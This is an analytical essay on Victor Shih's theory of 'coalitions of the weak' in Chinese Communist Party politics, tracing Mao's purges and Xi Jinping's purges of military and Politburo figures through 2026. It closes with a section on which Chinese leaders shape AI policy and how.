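# Victor Shih's "Coalitions of the Weak" and Chinese decisions on AI

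## What a coalition of the weak is, and how Mao built one

A coalition of the weak is a top leadership that a dictator fills with officials who lack the networks or the clean record needed to challenge him. Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego, coined the term and set out the idea in *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), a history of elite politics in the Chinese Communist Party from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping. The book is mainly about Mao, who kept absolute power until his death in 1976 even as his health and mind failed. Shih argues that by then nobody around Mao was strong enough to take power from him.

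A Chinese leader's choice of colleagues matters for artificial intelligence because a handful of party officials decide the country's largest policy questions, and their standing with the leader affects whether anyone can tell him he is wrong. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (2022), Shih said that only Mao had installed a true coalition of the weak, and that Xi seemed for the time being to be promoting people he trusted.

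### The party bodies

China's ministries answer to the party. Every five years a party congress chooses the Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members. The Politburo, normally some two dozen people, ranks above the Central Committee, and the Politburo Standing Committee, which has had seven members since 2012, ranks above the Politburo. Shih calls the Standing Committee the party's most powerful institution in *The Scribblers Mafia* (2022), the book's fourth chapter. Mao led the party as chairman, and Xi leads it as general secretary. The army also belongs to the party, and generals can sit on the Politburo. One joined in October 2026, about a year before Xi is expected to secure a fourth five-year term, according to the Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo and seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

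A seat on one of these bodies gives its holder formal power. Whether he can use it against a rival depends on informal power, meaning followers across the party and the army who will act on his word. Zhang Chunqiao, a propagandist whom Mao raised to the Standing Committee in 1973, understood the difference. When his daughter asked whether he felt triumphant, he replied, "Which revolutionary base area did I build? Which army did I lead?"

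### The argument, step by step

No dictator can rule alone, because repression and economic policy need people to carry them out, and those people need subordinates of their own. Shih told Christopher Marquis in 2023 that scholars of authoritarian regimes agree on this (*Victor Shih on 'coalitions of the weak' and how China is ruled*). His own contribution concerns whom the dictator should delegate to.

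The choice is hard because the dictator cannot see how strong his lieutenants are. In a one-party state everyone claims to be on the same side, and votes are a formality held after the real contest is over. Only an open fight shows whose support each lieutenant has, and by then it is too late for the dictator to act.

In the book's last chapter, *Conclusion and the Future of the Chinese Communist Party* (2022), Shih connects this blindness to a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin. Suppose three factions have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and any group can expel a weaker one. Any two factions together could expel the third, but the weaker partner would then be alone with a stronger one that could expel it. It therefore refuses to join, and all three factions stay. If the strongest then grows from 5 to 8 without the others noticing, it outweighs them combined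 and can expel them at will. The arrangement is no longer stable, but the other two may find out only when the purge starts.

Ambition makes this worse. An official just below the top leader has little chance of ordinary promotion but would gain enormous power by rising one more step, so a gamble can be worth taking. The leader knows this and has reason to act against the official first. No constitution or electorate restrains either of them.

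One remedy is to promote people who have proved loyal in the past, which Shih calls the factional strategy. But they may not stay loyal once they have large followings and come to think the leader is failing. Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping had both backed Mao in the party's internal struggles before 1949. By the early 1960s, according to Shih, they saw themselves as Mao's equals and thought they had every right to correct him.

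Appointing weak officials works differently, because they lack the means to rebel even if they want to. By weak, Shih means either junior officials with small political networks or senior ones who have committed a grave error, which the leader can use against them again whenever he likes. Weak officials can still be competent, and some of the generals Mao relied on had commanded troops since the 1930s.

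Shih argues that a weak official can govern if the party and the army are well institutionalised. Such an official can order a division to move, and the people below will move it because they obey the office. A younger or looser regime needs savvier lieutenants. Some support for this comes from the period after Mao died, when the hierarchy held even while top leaders were arresting one another. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, a review of a book by the historian Joseph Torigian, Shih (2023) pointed out that no county chief from an outlying province made a bid for power in Beijing, and that generals with hundreds of thousands of troops did not try for the top position.

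Shih has been less confident about this premise elsewhere. In the 2022 interview *China's Political 'Coalitions of the Weak'*, he told Mercy Kuo that if Xi promoted such officials, ambitious policies might fail because no one would listen to them. The two statements are consistent if people obey these officials' routine commands but not when a policy requires bargaining across agencies or pushing reluctant subordinates. Shih did not draw that distinction in either interview. It matters a good deal for how widely the argument applies, because building an industry is much more complex than moving a military division.

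Mao started with a coalition of the strong, made up of experienced officials who each had a large following of their own. The term describes who the top leaders are, whereas the factional strategy is a way of choosing them, so both can apply to the same leadership, as they did to Mao's in the 1950s.

### What the strategy costs

Weak officials make the leader more secure, but they do what the leader wants whatever the likely result, so the people best placed to see a bad policy failing don't resist it. Shih told China Leadership Monitor that this can profoundly harm the country and even the regime.

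Institutions also decay under a coalition of the weak, as Shih explained in a 2022 interview, UC San Diego's *Coalitions of the Weak*. Agencies acquire clear powers when the officials who run them fight for jurisdiction and pursue their own agendas. Weak officials do not dare do this, because building up a bureaucracy looks like building a power base. They carry out the leader's orders, sometimes only on paper. Shih told Kuo that by the end of Mao's life, institutionalised policymaking had stopped altogether and Mao made policy by oral dictate.

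The strategy works because lower officials obey whoever holds the office, but over time it weakens the institutions that produce that obedience. This is a bigger problem for a leader who adopts the strategy in his sixties and hopes to rule for another twenty years than for one near the end of his life.

### Mao among equals

The Communists spent the 1930s and 1940s fighting the Nationalists and the Japanese from scattered base areas. In each area, commanders and the junior officials under them formed loyalties that lasted after the victory of 1949. Party members called these networks "mountaintops". When the commanders became national leaders, each could count on local and central officials to do what he asked. The new state's institutions were weak, so these networks helped get things done.

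Mao managed the mountaintops by playing them off against one another, as in his purges of Gao Gang and Peng Dehuai. He also filled the upper ranks with people who had sided with him in earlier struggles, especially veterans of the First Front Army, with whom he had served. Shih's third chapter, *"Counterrevolutionary Splittists" in Mao's Ruling Coalition* (2022), treats this as a fair test of the factional strategy, which failed when Mao's prestige collapsed.

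The collapse came with the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that used confiscated grain to pay for a rapid industrial build-up. Shih gives the scale of the famine in *Coalition of the Strong* (2022). In normal times about 1 percent of a county's people died each year. In the early 1960s the rate passed 2 percent in 675 counties and cities, and in forty counties it passed 10 percent. The estimates he cites put the number of unnatural deaths at sixteen to thirty million. (Speaking to Marquis, he gave a higher range, 30 to 50 million.)

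Until then all the factions had deferred to Mao. Now senior figures such as Liu Shaoqi and Peng Zhen criticised him openly, a rival coalition of his former allies formed to sideline him, and even Deng, a protégé, sometimes acted independently. Shih treats this as the decisive evidence against relying on loyalists. Mao had promoted the men who turned on him for their loyalty, and they could risk opposing him because they had followers.

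### The purges and the replacements

Mao began removing the veterans in 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution. Shih does not claim that Mao had a complete plan. At first Mao replaced the veterans he purged with other veterans of the Long March, the Communists' retreat across China in 1934 and 1935. The replacements also disappointed him.

The historian Roderick MacFarquhar, Shih's adviser at Harvard, always regarded Tao Zhu as the key to the period. Mao promoted Tao after the first purges. Tao then used his position, his network and his knowledge of elite politics to protect and advance his own people, including some whom Mao clearly wanted gone. Mao purged him too. In 1967 other veterans whom Mao had meant to keep, among them Chen Yi and Tan Zhenlin, attacked the Red Guard movement at a meeting in Huairentang, a hall in the leadership compound. Their outburst surprised even Premier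 Zhou Enlai, and they fell from power as well. Shih thinks Mao gradually concluded over these two or three years that any veteran with a following would sooner or later use it for his own purposes.

Mao had two other groups to draw on. The larger was the veterans of the Fourth Front Army. Midway through the Long March, with the party close to extinction, this army had defied the Central Committee and gone south into Sichuan while the main column went north. Its leader, Zhang Guotao, set up a rival party centre. His officers carried the label "counter-revolutionary splittists" in their files for the rest of their careers. Mao had cultivated them since the 1940s, and Shih suspects Mao sensed early on that men with that record would be useful because they could never challenge him. One of them, Xu Xiangqian, survived the purges of 1967 because Mao needed a counterweight to Lin Biao, the defence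 minister.

The other group was the "scribblers" (*biganzi*, literally pen-holders), young ideologues who wrote propaganda. Zhang Chunqiao, the most successful, ranked below the head of a province in 1966 and sat on the Standing Committee seven years later. Shih compares the scribblers to pawns in chess, which a player can promote but can also give up with little loss. Mao sacrificed many of them, and China had plenty of propaganda writers to replace them.

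### Lin Biao

Lin was the one strong man who remained. The party congress of 1969 confirmed him as Mao's successor, and he had great influence over the army. Shih's fifth chapter, *Realizing the Coalition of the Weak* (2022), describes this arrangement as highly unstable even in theory. No third faction was powerful enough to restrain Mao and Lin, so each had reason to eliminate the other as soon as he thought he could. On September 13, 1971, Lin fled China by air and died when the plane crashed.

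Historians disagree about what led to Lin Biao's downfall. The Chinese government says that Lin plotted to assassinate Mao, that Mao had no choice but to move against him, and that Lin panicked. Frederick Teiwes, who wrote *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996) with Warren Sun, thinks Lin was largely innocent and tried to stay out of trouble until an ageing and paranoid Mao turned on him.

Shih places himself between them, somewhat closer to the official version, and gave Marquis two reasons. First, memoirs by Lin's sympathisers, who wrote after leaving prison and had little left to protect, indicate that around the 1970 party conference at Lushan, Lin encouraged colleagues to press for changes in party theory that Mao had not approved. Second, when Mao then asked Lin to prove his loyalty by purging Wu Faxian, the head of the air force and one of Lin's closest followers, Lin refused. Agreeing might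 have satisfied Mao, but it would have shrunk Lin's base and shown his other followers that they could not rely on him for protection. Refusing, however, looked like disobedience from a man who was supposed to wait to succeed Mao. Zhou Enlai had faced the same demand several times and had always given up his people. Shih argues that a wholly innocent Lin would have done the same.

That last step is the weakest. Shih's account of the dilemma explains why Lin might refuse without plotting anything, since a successor with no followers left is at the mercy of whoever comes next. The evidence Shih cites makes it hard to believe that Lin was passive, but it falls well short of showing a plan to kill Mao.

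The thesis depends on Mao's ability to press Lin so hard, not on settling this question. Without the Fourth Front Army veterans, Mao would have had to tolerate Lin or promote Lin's own followers in his place. Because he had them, he could credibly threaten to replace the whole faction. After the crash he did so, removing Lin's associates from the military and giving their posts to Fourth Front Army men.

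### The finished coalition and its end

Shih dates the full coalition of the weak from that autumn. The Politburo now consisted of young Red Guards and "mass representatives" (ordinary workers and farmers), tainted Fourth Front Army veterans, and a few surviving elders with little formal power. The book opens in mid-1975, with Mao, already sick, shaking hands with the Politburo. He greeted Deng by a familiar name, but told Wu Guixian, a vice premier and alternate Politburo member, that he did not know who she was. Wu had been a model worker before the Cultural Revolution, and Mao had recommended her promotion less than two years earlier.

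Mao put Deng and Ye Jianying over the Fourth Front Army generals because he did not trust their tainted record alone to keep them in line. Deng had commanded them in the 1940s, and Ye was the chief accuser over their old crime. This helps explain why Mao, who needed to strengthen his command of the military, brought back Deng in particular when so many veterans were available, a puzzle raised in a passage of Shih's book that DeLong (2025) reproduces in *DRAFT*. It also shows that Mao's last leadership was never purely a coalition of the weak, since he needed at least two men of real standing to control the rest.

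Mao's coalition collapsed quickly after he died in September 1976, as Shih describes in *The Collapse of the Coalition of the Weak and Power Sharing in the 1980s* (2022). Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, fell out with the Gang of Four, the radical group of Mao's wife Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Wang Hongwen and Yao Wenyuan. Hua had the four arrested with the backing of the Fourth Front Army veterans. But he now depended on soldiers with far more experience and larger networks than he had, and by the end of 1978 the party had sidelined him too. The generals had been harmless to Mao but became kingmakers after his death. Weakness in Shih's sense is therefore relative to a particular leader, and a successor does not inherit the security that weak colleagues gave his predecessor.

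### How Shih knows they were weak

The project began more than ten years before the book came out, when Shih was collecting biographies of the entire Chinese elite and noticed a group of generals who had kept their posts through the Cultural Revolution while thousands of others lost theirs. All of them had the "splittist" label in their files. A campaign whose stated purpose was to remove counter-revolutionaries should have destroyed these men first, but dozens of them rose to the most powerful commands in the army. Their rise is probably the best single piece of evidence for Shih's thesis, which explains it easily.

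The rest of the book combines documents with statistics. Its bibliography, *References* (2022), includes the party's rulings against Zhang Guotao and speeches from the Cultural Revolution. It also lists memoirs from several sides, by the Fourth Front Army commanders Xu Xiangqian and Chen Xilian, the propagandist Qi Benyu, and Wu Faxian, the air force chief whom Lin refused to purge. Memoirs by defeated politicians are self-serving in predictable ways, and this is perhaps most true of Wu's. The biographical material comes from *The Database of CCP Elite* (2015), which Shih built with Jonghyuk Lee and David Meyer.

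Shih turned to the statistics partly because his colleague Sam Popkin, a political scientist at UC San Diego, asked him as he was finishing the book, "How do you know these people are weak?" If the only sign of weakness is that an official never challenged Mao, then the claim that weak officials do not challenge the leader is true by definition. Shih needed a measure that did not depend on what the officials went on to do, so he plotted their network centrality, which satisfied Popkin.

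The version he used, degree centrality, is simple. Take an elite of $n$ people and let $a_{ij}$ equal 1 if officials $i$ and $j$ have a tie and 0 if they do not. Researchers often count a tie when two people worked in the same organisation at the same time. The centrality of official $i$ is then

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij},$$

or the share of the rest of the elite to whom $i$ has a tie. In an elite of 301 people, someone with ties to 60 of the others would score 0.2. A career spent in one propaganda office yields a low score, and one spent moving between provinces and central ministries yields a high one.

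A count of ties treats two people who shared an office as potential allies even if they loathed each other. More seriously, centrality captures only one of the two kinds of weakness. It can show that Zhang Chunqiao or Wu Guixian had few connections, but the Fourth Front Army veterans were well connected, and their weakness was a black mark from 1935 that centrality doesn't measure. For them Shih has to rely on the party's rulings and on what the generals did while Mao was alive, so that half of the argument is more open to Popkin's question.

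## Whether Xi Jinping rules through weak officials

Shih argues that Xi could take control of the party after 2012 because earlier leaders had filled it with weak officials. He thinks Xi might do the same, but does not say that Xi already has.

### How the veterans cleared Xi's way

Many veterans whom Mao had purged returned to office after his death, and each took charge of part of the party or government. By the 1980s they were old and needed successors. Shih (2022) gives them two motives in the book's seventh chapter, *Weak Successors*. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun, the other dominant elder, wanted loyal, well-educated people to take over as their own health failed. But the veterans, and even minister-level officials, did not want anyone below them who could compete with them. Each therefore ran a small coalition of the weak within his own domain.

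The people who rose this way were technocrats with few connections, such as Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao. Shih told China Leadership Monitor that they never challenged the veterans, who kept steering policy after they retired while the technocrats led in name. By his account, Deng influenced major policies until he lost consciousness in about 1995.

The obvious alternative was to promote princelings, the children of high-ranking revolutionaries. They had grown up among the families that ran the party and the army, which gave them connections that a technocrat might never acquire. Most veterans resisted promoting them because they remembered the princelings' activism as Red Guards in the Cultural Revolution and feared that such well-connected people would meddle in their domains. A few senior veterans still fast-tracked their own children. By the 2010s Xi, whose father Xi Zhongxun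 had been a vice premier, was one of the few princelings left among the party's civilian leaders.

In the three-faction model, the faction of strength 5 has to be careful because the other two together outweigh it. If the others had a strength of 1 each, even four of them couldn't stop it. Xi had to get past a few other princelings, notably Bo Xilai and Li Yuanchao, but Shih argues that the technocrats were then unable to fight back. It made sense for each veteran to pick a successor who could not threaten him, but together they left the party with nobody who could restrain a strong leader.

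One problem with this argument is that a weak appointee can become stronger in office. Jiang had no national following when Deng picked him in 1989. Yet he chaired the Central Military Commission, which controls the army, until 2004, two years after he gave up the party leadership. His allies sat on the Standing Committee well into Hu's time. The veterans' choices in the 1980s therefore can't fully explain why Xi met so little resistance a generation later. Shih himself treats the shortage of princelings as only one of the preconditions for Xi's dominance.

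### The leadership Xi chose in 2022

At the party congress of October 2022, Xi got a Standing Committee of his own choosing. Shih discussed the committee in two interviews and concluded in both that Xi was following a factional strategy for the time being. The table combines Shih's comments on the other six members.

| Member | Connection to Xi | Following |
|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang | Former secretary | Dense network in one interview, limited faction in the other |
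| Zhao Leji | Deep family ties | Not discussed |
| Wang Huning | None mentioned | Extremely small, after a career spent mostly in a think tank |
| Cai Qi | Former secretary | Limited |
| Ding Xuexiang | Former secretary | Small |
| Li Xi | Deep family ties | Large faction of his own |

Wang is clearly a weak official and Li Xi clearly a strong one, but Ding, a vice premier with a role in AI policy, is harder to classify. Shih told China Leadership Monitor that Ding was one of the former secretaries whom Xi trusts, and that Wang was the only member who fitted the weak profile. But he told Marquis that Ding, like Wang, was an exception. Ding had gone straight from Shanghai to the party's central office in Beijing and had never worked anywhere else, so he knew relatively few people.

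Both descriptions can be true. Xi may have picked Ding for his loyalty, his small network or both, and the appointment would look the same from outside. The difference would show only if Ding's loyalty faded, because he would still lack the followers to act on his discontent.

Li Qiang, the premier, raises a different difficulty. Shih told Marquis that Li was a prime example of a densely networked official, but told China Leadership Monitor that all the new members except Li Xi were "sycophants with limited factions". Both statements could be true, since a network is not the same as a faction. Before the congress, Shih had measured the networks of likely Standing Committee members and found that they overlapped heavily with Xi's, because so many of the candidates had served in Zhejiang and Fujian, where Xi built his career.

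Degree centrality ignores this overlap. Take two officials who each have ties to 60 people in an elite of 301, so that both score 0.2. One shares fifty of those contacts with Xi and the other shares five. In a dispute with Xi, the official with fifty shared contacts has only ten people who owe Xi nothing, while his colleague has fifty-five. A stricter measure would count only the ties that an official does not share with the leader $x$:

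$$I_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i,x} a_{ij}\,(1-a_{xj}).$$

The two officials would then score about 0.03 and 0.18. If Li Qiang resembles the official with the lower score, he is well connected but has little power of his own, and it becomes hard to distinguish a factional strategy from a coalition of the weak.

I wouldn't push this too far, though, because shared contacts can change sides. Liu Shaoqi and Deng also drew on a party elite with many ties to Mao, and many of those people stopped deferring to him after the famine. Contacts that a lieutenant shares with the leader don't threaten the leader as long as he looks successful.

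Shih did not think Xi needed weak colleagues to be dominant. He told China Leadership Monitor that no official could stand up to Xi after the purges of the army and the security services, and certainly not after Wang Qishan, who had run the anti-corruption campaign, left the Standing Committee in 2017. Xi's followers also came from different parts of his faction, so he could balance them against one another.

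### The forecast and the purges

Shih expected this arrangement to work in the short term. He saw a risk that Xi's followers would fight among themselves, as in the quarrels of 1967, which brought down even veterans Mao had wanted to keep. He said another such "ruckus" could lead to a new round of purges and then to the promotion of more junior and weaker officials. He told Marquis that it was too early to know whether a coalition of the weak would emerge, but that if it did, it would start to appear at the 2027 congress or the one after.

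The purges went furthest in the army. In November 2024 the defence ministry suspended Admiral Miao Hua, who oversaw the army's political and organisational work. Wu Guoguang, a researcher at Stanford, noted in ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping’s Purges Have Escalated. Here’s Why They Are Unlikely to Stop* (2025) that Miao was the second to fall of the six men who had joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022. He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission and a Politburo member, fell in 2025. On January 24, 2026, Beijing announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, another member of the commission. GZERO Media (2026) pointed out that five of the commission's seven members had now fallen since 2023, and that Xi had picked all five himself.

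Zhang's fall was the most surprising. His father had fought alongside Xi's in the revolution, and Zhang had distinguished himself in the 1979 war with Vietnam and backed Xi since 2012.

The party has expelled civilian leaders too. When the Central Committee met for its fifth plenum in October 2026, 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) reports that this was 279 of the 376 people the party named to the committee in 2022, so more than a quarter were missing. The meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior party members, including Zhang and Liu Jianchao, a diplomat once expected to become foreign minister.

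Less than a month later, on November 24, the party announced that it was investigating Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai. He was the fourth sitting Politburo member to fall in the current cycle, after He Weidong, Zhang and the provincial leader Ma Xingrui. In ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026), an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group called the pattern unprecedented. None of the four sat on the Standing Committee.

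Chen had been president of Tsinghua University, environment minister and mayor of Beijing (Lin 2026, *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation*). Tan (2026) wrote in *The political puzzle of Shanghai party chief Chen Jining’s rise and fall* that his career had seemed to offer clues to the kind of leadership Xi wanted. The Shanghai post often leads to the Standing Committee. Xi got it in 2007, after the party removed an earlier Shanghai secretary (Bishop 2026, *Another Politburo member goes down*). Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, had no idea what had got Chen into trouble.

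### Why the purges do not settle the question

The further purges under Xi only weakly support Shih's forecast, because predicting them was fairly safe. A senior discipline official told reporters after the plenum that the party had punished 7.9 million people since late 2012, over 960 of them senior officials. Shih also made the more specific prediction that infighting among Xi's followers would cause the purges and that weaker officials would replace those removed.

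The evidence on what caused the purges is poor. Some observers think that He Weidong and Miao Hua, both protégés of Xi, targeted Zhang Youxia's network and that Zhang retaliated, which would be close to what Shih had in mind. *What Zhang Youxia's Purge Could Mean for China's 21st Party Congress* (2026), from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, found accusations of faction-building in the official language about Zhang and Liu Zhenli. That is some support for a political motive, but the party chooses the accusations, so they may not reflect the real reason.

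Jerdén, Johansson and Ledberg (2026), in *Making sense of Zhang Youxia’s downfall*, tallied the explanations given in a broad range of expert assessments. Most analysts thought Xi had sidelined Zhang because he had become too influential, while others cited corruption or disagreements over Taiwan. The tally is a good guide to what experts believe, but those experts were mostly working from the same few official announcements.

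Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, examined the biographical records of the purged officers. He found more support for the view that most of the dismissals were meant to clean up corruption-prone parts of the army so that it would be ready for combat by its centenary in 2027. This seriously challenges purely factional explanations of the purges as a whole. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Xi feared Zhang in particular, since Zhang's dismissal, the most important one, could have been about power even if most of the others were about corruption.

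Chen Jining's case is even harder to interpret. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, place him in a network of officials from Tsinghua led by Chen Xi, a former head of the party's personnel department, who retired in the summer of 2026. They suggest that Chen Jining may have been vulnerable because he had lost his patron, which would mean he fell because he was weak. But they also raise the possibility that Xi is removing people and networks that could challenge him before the congress, in which case Chen Jining fell because he was too strong. Shih's thesis is compatible with both explanations, since Mao removed powerful veterans and also sacrificed scribblers when it suited him, so Chen Jining's fall provides little evidence for it.

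The replacements are more informative. If Xi were building a faction, he would fill the vacancies with people who have worked for him, including some with followings of their own. If he were building a coalition of the weak, he would prefer officials with few ties or a damaging record, whether or not he knew them well. If he mainly wanted a less corrupt army, he would look for able officers with good records and have no particular reason to avoid well-connected ones.

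So far Xi has left many of the most important posts empty. Five of the seven seats on the military commission were still vacant in early December 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Discipline Will Define China’s 2027 “Campaign” Season* (2026). Zhang Shengmin, a key figure in the anti-corruption campaign, is the one general to gain from the upheaval. He kept his seat on the commission and joined the Politburo in October. His rise shows that Xi values people who investigate others, but one promotion isn't enough to establish that he prefers weak officials.

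The Central Committee offers a larger sample. The Carnegie Endowment reports that 40 percent of the alternates who recently became full members were born in the 1970s, and describes these younger politicians as untested. I think this is weak evidence of the turn to junior officials that Shih thought might come. Officials born in the 1970s are now roughly 47 to 56, a normal age to reach the upper ranks as an older generation retires. Under the party's constitution, alternates also fill vacancies in order of the votes they received at the last congress, so these promotions partly reflect choices made in 2022.

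The Carnegie Endowment sees a clean record becoming a test for promotion. A leader who insisted on that would give up the hold that a damaging past provides. Tatlow and Feng, however, argue that corruption is the norm in a one-party system and useful for controlling officials. If they are right, Xi already has compromising information on nearly every official and does not need to seek out tainted people. But a secret offence that half the leadership has also committed is unlikely to isolate an official the way the "splittist" label isolated the Fourth Front Army generals. Everyone knew about the generals' offence, and most of the party's other veterans had not committed it.

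The congress in the second half of 2027 should provide a much better test, because Xi will have to name a new Politburo, Standing Committee and military commission. If the newcomers have unusually few ties compared with earlier appointees at the same stage of their careers, and few of them have ever worked for Xi, that would be good evidence for a coalition of the weak. A new group of former aides from Zhejiang and Fujian would again point to the factional strategy.

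Even then, age complicates the comparison. Xi left Zhejiang in 2007, so a colleague there who was 35 at the time will be 55 in 2027, and the older ones are retiring. Xi may promote less familiar and less connected people simply because he is running out of old colleagues.

### Networks, prestige and guns

All of this assumes that an official's network is the right thing to measure. Shih's book has impressed other China specialists. David M. Lampton, reviewing it in *China Quarterly*, called it "a monumental book for specialists", though the publisher selected that line, so it is little guide to any reservations he had. *Perspectives on Politics* ran a Critical Dialogue on the book in June 2023. Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, published in 2022, the same year as Shih's book, offers the most direct alternative to Shih's account of how leaders win and lose power.

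Torigian studied the struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao, and argues that the contenders with the most prestige and the best access to armed force won, manipulating information along the way. Many political scientists had instead treated such struggles as bargaining, in which each contender offers policies and positions to other powerful officials until he has a winning coalition. After Stalin died, his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suddenly favoured liberalisation and more flexible economic policies. His colleagues still had him executed, because nobody could trust a man with his reputation for mass murder. In Beijing, Jiang Qing and Zhang Chunqiao were open to some changes in economic policy and expected to share power with Hua Guofeng, but Hua and the veterans still sent the Central Guard Unit to arrest them.

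Shih found much of this persuasive when he reviewed the book, especially its treatment of the army and the secret police as more than ordinary players. He objected mainly that Torigian dismisses institutions too readily. Torigian holds that rules are strong only if a powerful third party enforces them. Shih replied that people can strengthen a rule simply by following it, because each time they do, it becomes more credible and harder to break. He applied this to prestige, arguing that the Long March veterans had it partly because they spent years disparaging everyone outside their group, a habit he regards as an informal institution.

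He also listed things the book leaves unexplained. One is why the Gang of Four couldn't defend themselves, even though they got on well with Ding Sheng, who commanded the Nanjing Military Region. Another is why neither the Gang nor Hua, who had been minister of public security, used that ministry against their rivals, though it had become widely feared during the Cultural Revolution. These are good questions, and they are awkward for a theory based on networks, because the Gang's tie to a regional commander did little to help them when they were arrested in Beijing.

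Shih's and Torigian's accounts often agree about Xi's leadership. Zhang Youxia had a large network, combat experience, a famous revolutionary father and authority over troops, so both would have reason to consider him the most dangerous man near Xi. The accounts differ over someone like Cai Qi. Shih thinks Cai's faction is limited, which by his account makes Cai fairly harmless. But Cai is director of the party's General Office, the post Wang Dongxing held in 1976 when guards under his command arrested the Gang of Four. If access to force decides power struggles, Cai matters more than the number of his ties suggests.

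Li Xi's position counts against the view that Xi already has a coalition of the weak. Li has the largest following of Xi's six colleagues, and Xi put him in charge of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates the others. A leader mainly worried about strong lieutenants would probably have chosen someone else. Mao did something similar when he put Deng and Ye Jianying over the Fourth Front Army generals, but he had already surrounded those two with weak men. Xi seems to be relying on something else, perhaps the control over the army and the investigators that let him remove Zhang without open resistance from the generals.

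## Who would decide on advanced AI in China, and with what aims

Shih applied his view of Xi's rule to AI in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, a May 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel was mainly interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Shih expected the party to fund AI generously while also developing the means to stop it.

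### Shih's reasoning

One of the argument's three premises is that nobody argues with Xi, because he has moved most decisions from the Standing Committee to leading small groups. These party bodies, some of which are now called commissions, bring officials from several agencies together under one senior leader to settle policy in one field. Standing Committee members were formally equal, so they debated and occasionally overruled the general secretary. In a leading small group chaired by Xi, almost everyone else is a vice premier, a minister or a provincial governor, and ranks below him. The premier might have similar standing, but Shih thinks even he would not dare to disagree. Before each meeting Xi gets a briefing book with the policy options, and whichever he picks in effect becomes law.

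Another premise is that Xi has delegated AI to Ding Xuexiang, who owes him his career. Ding worked directly under Xi for only one year, in Shanghai, and Shih has never found out why Xi trusted him so completely afterwards. He guesses that Ding passed on information about other Shanghai leaders when Xi needed to break up Jiang Zemin's stronghold there. Ding moved to Xi's personal office in 2013 and later ran it.

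The last premise is Shih's view that the party puts its own power first. He thinks it would accept slower growth or some deaths before it gave up control of the banks or let scientists become more independent. The party also gives high priority to competition with the United States, which Xi personally wants to win.

If this is right, AI will get money because Xi wants it to and no one will object. The party will also want a way to shut AI down, because it fears that someone abroad or in its own ranks could use AI to take power.

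Shih thought it mattered which official ended up in charge. He said Xi trusts some people who have performed badly, "maybe precisely because they're not very good", since they depend on him. His example was He Lifeng, the vice premier for finance, whom Shih blames for a property bubble in Tianjin that left a district the size of Manhattan full of empty offices.

This is the interview's clearest link to the book, but it changes the book's argument. The alleged weakness of He Lifeng is poor judgement, whereas the book does not use weakness to mean incompetence. He Lifeng also seems to have a following, since he ran the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, until 2022, and a protégé of his runs it now. Shih rated Ding, Xi's choice for AI, much higher, placing him in the top quarter of the Politburo, and perhaps the top two or three, as a person to run AI.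 Ding's technical training is in metal forging, but he has political skill and spent decades in Shanghai among private companies and foreign investors.

### Who holds which post

Official sources confirm only part of what Shih said about Ding's posts. Ding heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party set up in 2023 to coordinate science policy. Goodrich (2024) calls the commission secretive in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China’s New Central Science and Technology Commission*. Ding's role became public in 2024, as Zheng reported in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*. The state news agency Xinhua again identified him as the commission's head in January 2026, in *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress*.

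Shih also said that Ding had run the office of the party's cyberspace commission since 2022, with Xi as the commission's chairman. This appears to be a mistake. The party appointed Zhuang Rongwen in 2018 to head the office, which is better known as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator (Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head*, 2018). Xi also seems to have given up the commission's chair. Sources told the South China Morning Post that Cai Qi had taken over internet policy (*Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, lists Cai as chairman in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy that he wrote after the US-China summit of May 2026.

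The error matters because Shih thought AI came under the cyberspace commission and therefore under Ding. The CAC has led in writing and enforcing China's binding AI rules, and companies must register their models with it and test them before release. Cai therefore oversees most of the existing controls on AI, while Ding's commission deals with research strategy. Sheehan's guide connects three other senior leaders to AI.

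| Leader | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Ding Xuexiang | Chairs the science commission; his government portfolio covers the NDRC and the finance ministry |
| Cai Qi | Chairs the cyberspace commission, whose office regulates AI |
| Li Qiang | As premier, leads the State Council, which issues the main AI development plans |
| He Lifeng | Has close ties to the NDRC, which coordinates AI policy; likely counterpart of the US Treasury secretary in AI talks |
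| Zhang Guoqing | Oversees the industry ministry, which handles industrial uses and much technical work |

Shih's account of leading small groups also needs some adjustment, since Xi chairs neither of the two commissions most concerned with AI. Zheng took Ding's appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. Ministers may be no more willing to argue with Ding or Cai than with Xi, but Ding, Cai and Li all sit on the Standing Committee and could disagree with one another. Their freedom to disagree probably ends once Xi states a preference. Shih told Patel that Xi purges Politburo members who are then slow to comply.

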